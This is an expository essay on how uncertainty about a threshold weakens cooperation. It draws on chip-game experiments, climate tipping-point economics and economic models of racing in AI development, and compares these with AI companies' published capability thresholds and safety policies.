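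When players knew that the threshold was 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups reached it. In both failures, a single player bought far fewer chips than promised. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, since all 10 groups succeeded when it could be anything from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought only 77 on average. Nine of the ten groups had no chance of avoiding the loss, and the other had a 7% chance. Players facing this uncertain threshold had pledged about 16 chips each but bought about 8.

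### The value of the last chip

Suppose the threshold is 150 and each player has agreed to buy 15 chips. A player who buys only 14 saves €1 but loses €15.05, the €15 penalty plus the €0.05 the chip would have paid. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* says that in such cases nature itself enforces the agreement.

Suppose the threshold could be anywhere from 140 to 160, and each player has agreed to buy 16 chips to be safe. A player who buys one fewer saves €1. Doing so raises the chance of the €15 loss by only 1 in 20, which costs the player €0.75 on average, plus the €0.05, for a total of €0.80. The group loses €8, but the other nine players bear most of that. If everyone stops at the ten cheap chips, the group has 100 chips and is certain to suffer the loss.

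If the range of possible thresholds is w chips wide, the last €1 chip returns 0.05 + 15/w euros to its buyer. This equals the price when w is 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with 500 students:

| Possible thresholds | Return to buyer (€) | Return to group (€) | Groups that avoided the loss |
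|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 15.05 | 150.50 | 8 of 10 |
| 145–155 | 1.55 | 15.50 | 4 of 10 for certain, the others with at least a 30% chance |
| 140–160 | 0.80 | 8.00 | None |
| 135–165 | 0.55 | 5.50 | None |
| 100–200 | 0.20 | 2.00 | None for certain, one with a 7% chance |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results exactly, so the later paper probably reuses those games. The new evidence is the sharp drop between the second and third rows, even though both have the same average threshold. Cooperation in this game has something like its own tipping point, which depends on how precisely people know where the threshold is.

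### A warning halfway through

In these games, the players' information never changed. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, added a warning partway through. They gave 240 people $40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute $0, $2 or $4. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of their remaining money. Some groups began with a range of $0 to $240 and learned unexpectedly, after five rounds, that the range was narrower:

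| What the group knew about the threshold | Average total ($) | Chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | 101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84–156 | 109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108–132 | 124 | 61% |

The narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The improvement from 42% to 61% could still be due to chance, because there were only ten groups of each kind. Groups that received the narrow warning could have guaranteed their safety by contributing $22 per player, $2 more than it took to reach the middle of the range, but only two of the ten did so.

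Climate estimates are less precise than even the wide warning, which put the threshold within 30% of its central value. Estimates of Greenland's threshold range from about half the central estimate to twice it, and detecting rising variance does not narrow that range. A correct alarm might therefore do little to change how governments behave.

A warning also has to come early enough for people to act on it. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) compares the lead time before a crossing with the time people need to decide and act. It adds that people should take an action that has benefits and no downsides whether or not there is a warning.

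### Putting a price on an unknown threshold

A single planner who controls all emissions has no rivals to worry about, but still has to decide how much warming to risk. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, assume that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature reached so far, T, and an upper limit of 4.27°C. Warming by a further d degrees then carries a risk of

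h = d / (4.27 − T)

If warming rises without crossing the threshold, the planner learns that the threshold must be higher. It must then lie in a smaller range, so the next increase of the same size is riskier. An extra 0.1°C carries a risk of about 3% of crossing the threshold at 1°C of warming and 8% at 3°C.

In this model, each tonne of carbon dioxide makes a crossing more likely and changes how much harm a crossing would do, two effects that an ordinary climate model leaves out. Lemoine and Traeger simulated one tipping point that makes the climate more sensitive to carbon dioxide and another that weakens the natural processes removing it from the air. In the strongest versions, the best carbon tax in 2015 rose from about $10 a tonne to $13.50 with the first tipping point and $14 with the second. Peak warming fell from 3.3°C to 2.8°C and 3.0°C, respectively. These amounts depend heavily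 on the assumed range for the threshold and on the economic model. In *Watch Your Step*, Lemoine and Traeger (2014) likewise find that the best peak temperature falls by up to 0.5°C and that the effect on the tax grows over time.

Taking small steps does not by itself make a crossing less likely. Under the formula above, warming from 1°C to 2°C carries a 31% risk whether it happens in one step or in ten steps of 0.1°C, if the planner is going to 2°C regardless. Small steps help because the planner observes how the climate responds to each one and can change course soon after a crossing. In the simulations with the more sensitive climate, the planner cut emissions sharply at that point. These cuts worked much better if there was still relatively little carbon dioxide in the air.

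### Finding out late

This advantage disappears if the planner can't tell that a crossing has happened. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026), crossing a threshold triggers a catastrophe after a random delay, and the planner sees nothing until it arrives. At any moment there is some probability that earlier actions have already triggered the catastrophe, which Liski and Salanié call the "legacy of the past".

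Suppose a step had a probability p of triggering the catastrophe, and the delay averages D years, with the same chance of ending in any year. After t quiet years, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the catastrophe is on its way:

p·exp(−t/D) / (1 − p + p·exp(−t/D))

If p is 30% and D is 20 years, the probability falls to 14% after 20 quiet years and to 2% after 60. If D is 2,000 years, the estimated collapse time of West Antarctica's ice, the probability is still almost 30% after 20 quiet years, so the planner learns almost nothing from them.

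The best policy depends on whether restraint still helps once the catastrophe is under way. Liski and Salanié use the example of a virus whose spread could cause the health system to collapse. If reducing infections after the collapse would do little to limit the harm, a planner who suspects that collapse is coming should tolerate more infections and keep the economy open until it happens. If reducing them would help a great deal, the planner should start with a strict lockdown and relax it as time passes without a collapse. Infections may eventually exceed their original level. Ice sheets seem closer to the second case, because cooling soon enough after an overshoot can still save most of the ice.

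Late discovery may also justify a fixed limit. *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle* examines a cap on a risky activity, where nobody can adjust the cap for a set period. The cap is irrelevant if the decision-maker learns immediately that the threshold has been crossed. If the crossing stays hidden, the plan that looks best to the decision-maker today will no longer look best to them later, which may give them a reason to commit to the cap in advance.

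### Economic models of AI

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) asks how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI when it might turn out to be disastrous. In the paper's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster will ever occur, and if it does, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then cannot go back to the old one, and the damage is one to five times what those sectors produce. Each year without a disaster lowers the probability that one will ever occur, to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

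Adoption should therefore start slowly and speed up later. If the new technology raises productivity by 2.6% a year, compared with 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises productivity by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because a more powerful technology can do more damage, while a short delay barely reduces the large benefits in the distant future. Private firms adopt too quickly in this model because they bear only part of the damage. Taxes on use can correct this, and so can a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors.

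But this model has no capability threshold. The disaster arrives at a random time, however widely people use the technology, so society learns about the danger only by waiting. If a dangerous ability appears only in a more capable AI system, people might learn little about it from decades of experience with today's systems.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the danger of having a capable model in use, which builds up every month, from the danger of training a stronger model with unknown properties, which builds up with each gain in capability. A 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year, even if capability doesn't increase. Lemoine and Traeger's threshold resembles the danger of training, because the risk comes from going further. Slowing down doesn't automatically reduce either danger, and it prolongs exposure to the monthly one. It helps only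 if it gives people time to make AI safer or to notice trouble early enough to respond.

How much that time would achieve is very uncertain. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a 75% probability of catastrophe if AI development runs at full speed, taking 18 months to go from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. The probability falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Moving all computing power into safety research gives that research 20 times its previous share but speeds up learning by a factor of only about 2.7. These figures follow from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from data.

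*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models competition between two companies that choose how fast to improve their AI. Safety research and public institutions set a safety threshold that rises at a fixed rate. The risk of disaster is zero until the leading company gets ahead of that threshold. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

Suppose that racing makes both companies' profits grow by 4% a year and that safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. If the companies keep pace with safety instead, their profits grow by 2% a year. Even if they could trust each other completely, both would rather race unless racing carried a constant disaster risk of more than 2% a year. They would accept such a high risk because they count only their own lost profits.

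At higher risks, both companies would prefer restraint, but over an intermediate range of risk each still races if it expects the other to. Racing stops being an equilibrium only when the risk is higher still. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain if companies can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a company that breaks the agreement can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

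The companies in this model know exactly where the safety threshold is. The student experiments suggest that cooperation would be harder if they didn't know this, but neither Fudenberg and Koh nor Acemoglu and Lensman test that prediction in their models.

### Thresholds in company policies

AI companies have set their own thresholds. Anthropic published the first policy setting such thresholds in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI.

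OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines "High" capability as the power to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" capability as the power to open up entirely new ones. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with High capability, and during development for one with Critical capability. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels.

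Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from a threshold. Otherwise it had to add stronger safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) relies more on a safety roadmap and on risk reports with external review, and sets out recommendations for the whole industry in a separate section. By July 2026 the policy had reached version 3.3.

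The distance that a company needs to leave before a threshold depends on how much a model can improve between tests. Earlier versions of the policies set test intervals in terms of effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for better methods:

| Policy | Test again after |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | A twofold increase |
| Anthropic, 2025 | A fourfold increase, or six months of further refinement |
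| Google DeepMind, 2024 | A sixfold increase, or three months of further refinement |

None of these intervals guarantees a warning, because a model can consistently pass a test that the previous model always failed, as happened with AISI's hardest cyber range. Intervals measured in months also become less safe if progress speeds up. In the 18-month scenario above, AI covers the upper half of its capability range in the last three months, so a company that tested every three months could miss that entire half between two tests.

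### When models reached the line

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not determined whether the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It applied the stronger safeguards because it could not rule out that the model had crossed it.

OpenAI faced a more serious case with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, reports that tests over the previous few days had shown large advances in hacking ability. The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. Its framework required safeguards during development at that level, so it had to act as soon as it reached that conclusion. OpenAI restricted work on the model that month.

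In both cases, the company acted as though the model had crossed the threshold when it might not have. Most groups of students were less cautious and bought too few chips to cover the whole range. Caution is easier for a company acting alone, though, and the company must still decide how much doubt justifies it.

An AI company can set a capability threshold well short of the danger, so that crossing it leaves time to prepare. It can also publish the threshold, which gives everyone the same target. A climate threshold, by contrast, is a property of the ice or the ocean, and nobody can choose where it lies.

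The drawback of a written threshold is that crossing it does no harm in itself. In the chip game, a player who ignored a known threshold lost €15, but a company that ignores its own threshold may lose nothing, and it can also rewrite the rule. OpenAI has said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. GovAI thinks it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow in practice, but adds that the effect of Anthropic's revision will depend on how the company carries it out and how others react. Nobody knows how far any of these thresholds is from the level of capability that would cause a catastrophe.

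### Rivals and doubters

The students could gain by saving money, but none gained an advantage over the others by taking the group closer to the threshold, whereas AI companies do gain an advantage over their rivals this way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar conflict between two states, in which waiting gives each state more time to learn about safety but may cause it to lose the race.

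Companies can still recognise a common interest. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to let safety research and institutions catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Over 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies. Players in the chip game who faced an uncertain threshold also proposed ambitious targets, then bought about half of what they had pledged, which is a reason not to rely too much on such statements.

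Some people also doubt that a dangerous threshold exists. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that institutions set the pace of change, for instance, there is less reason to fear one particular level of capability. Such doubt weakens cooperation even among people who accept the rest of the argument. In the version of the chip game with thresholds from 145 to 155, the last €1 chip returns €1.55 to a player who is sure the threshold is real. For a player who thinks there is a 60% chance that it is real, the expected return is €0.95, less than the chip costs.

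Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that countries should not rely on fear of a threshold to enforce an agreement. They point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed outside it. In the game with thresholds from 140 to 160, a fine of just over €0.20 for each missing chip would make buying a full share the better choice for every player, provided the others did too. An AI agreement could similarly attach penalties to a chosen capability threshold without anyone knowing where the real danger begins. However, the players could count one another's chips, while outsiders may never have tested an AI company's most capable model.
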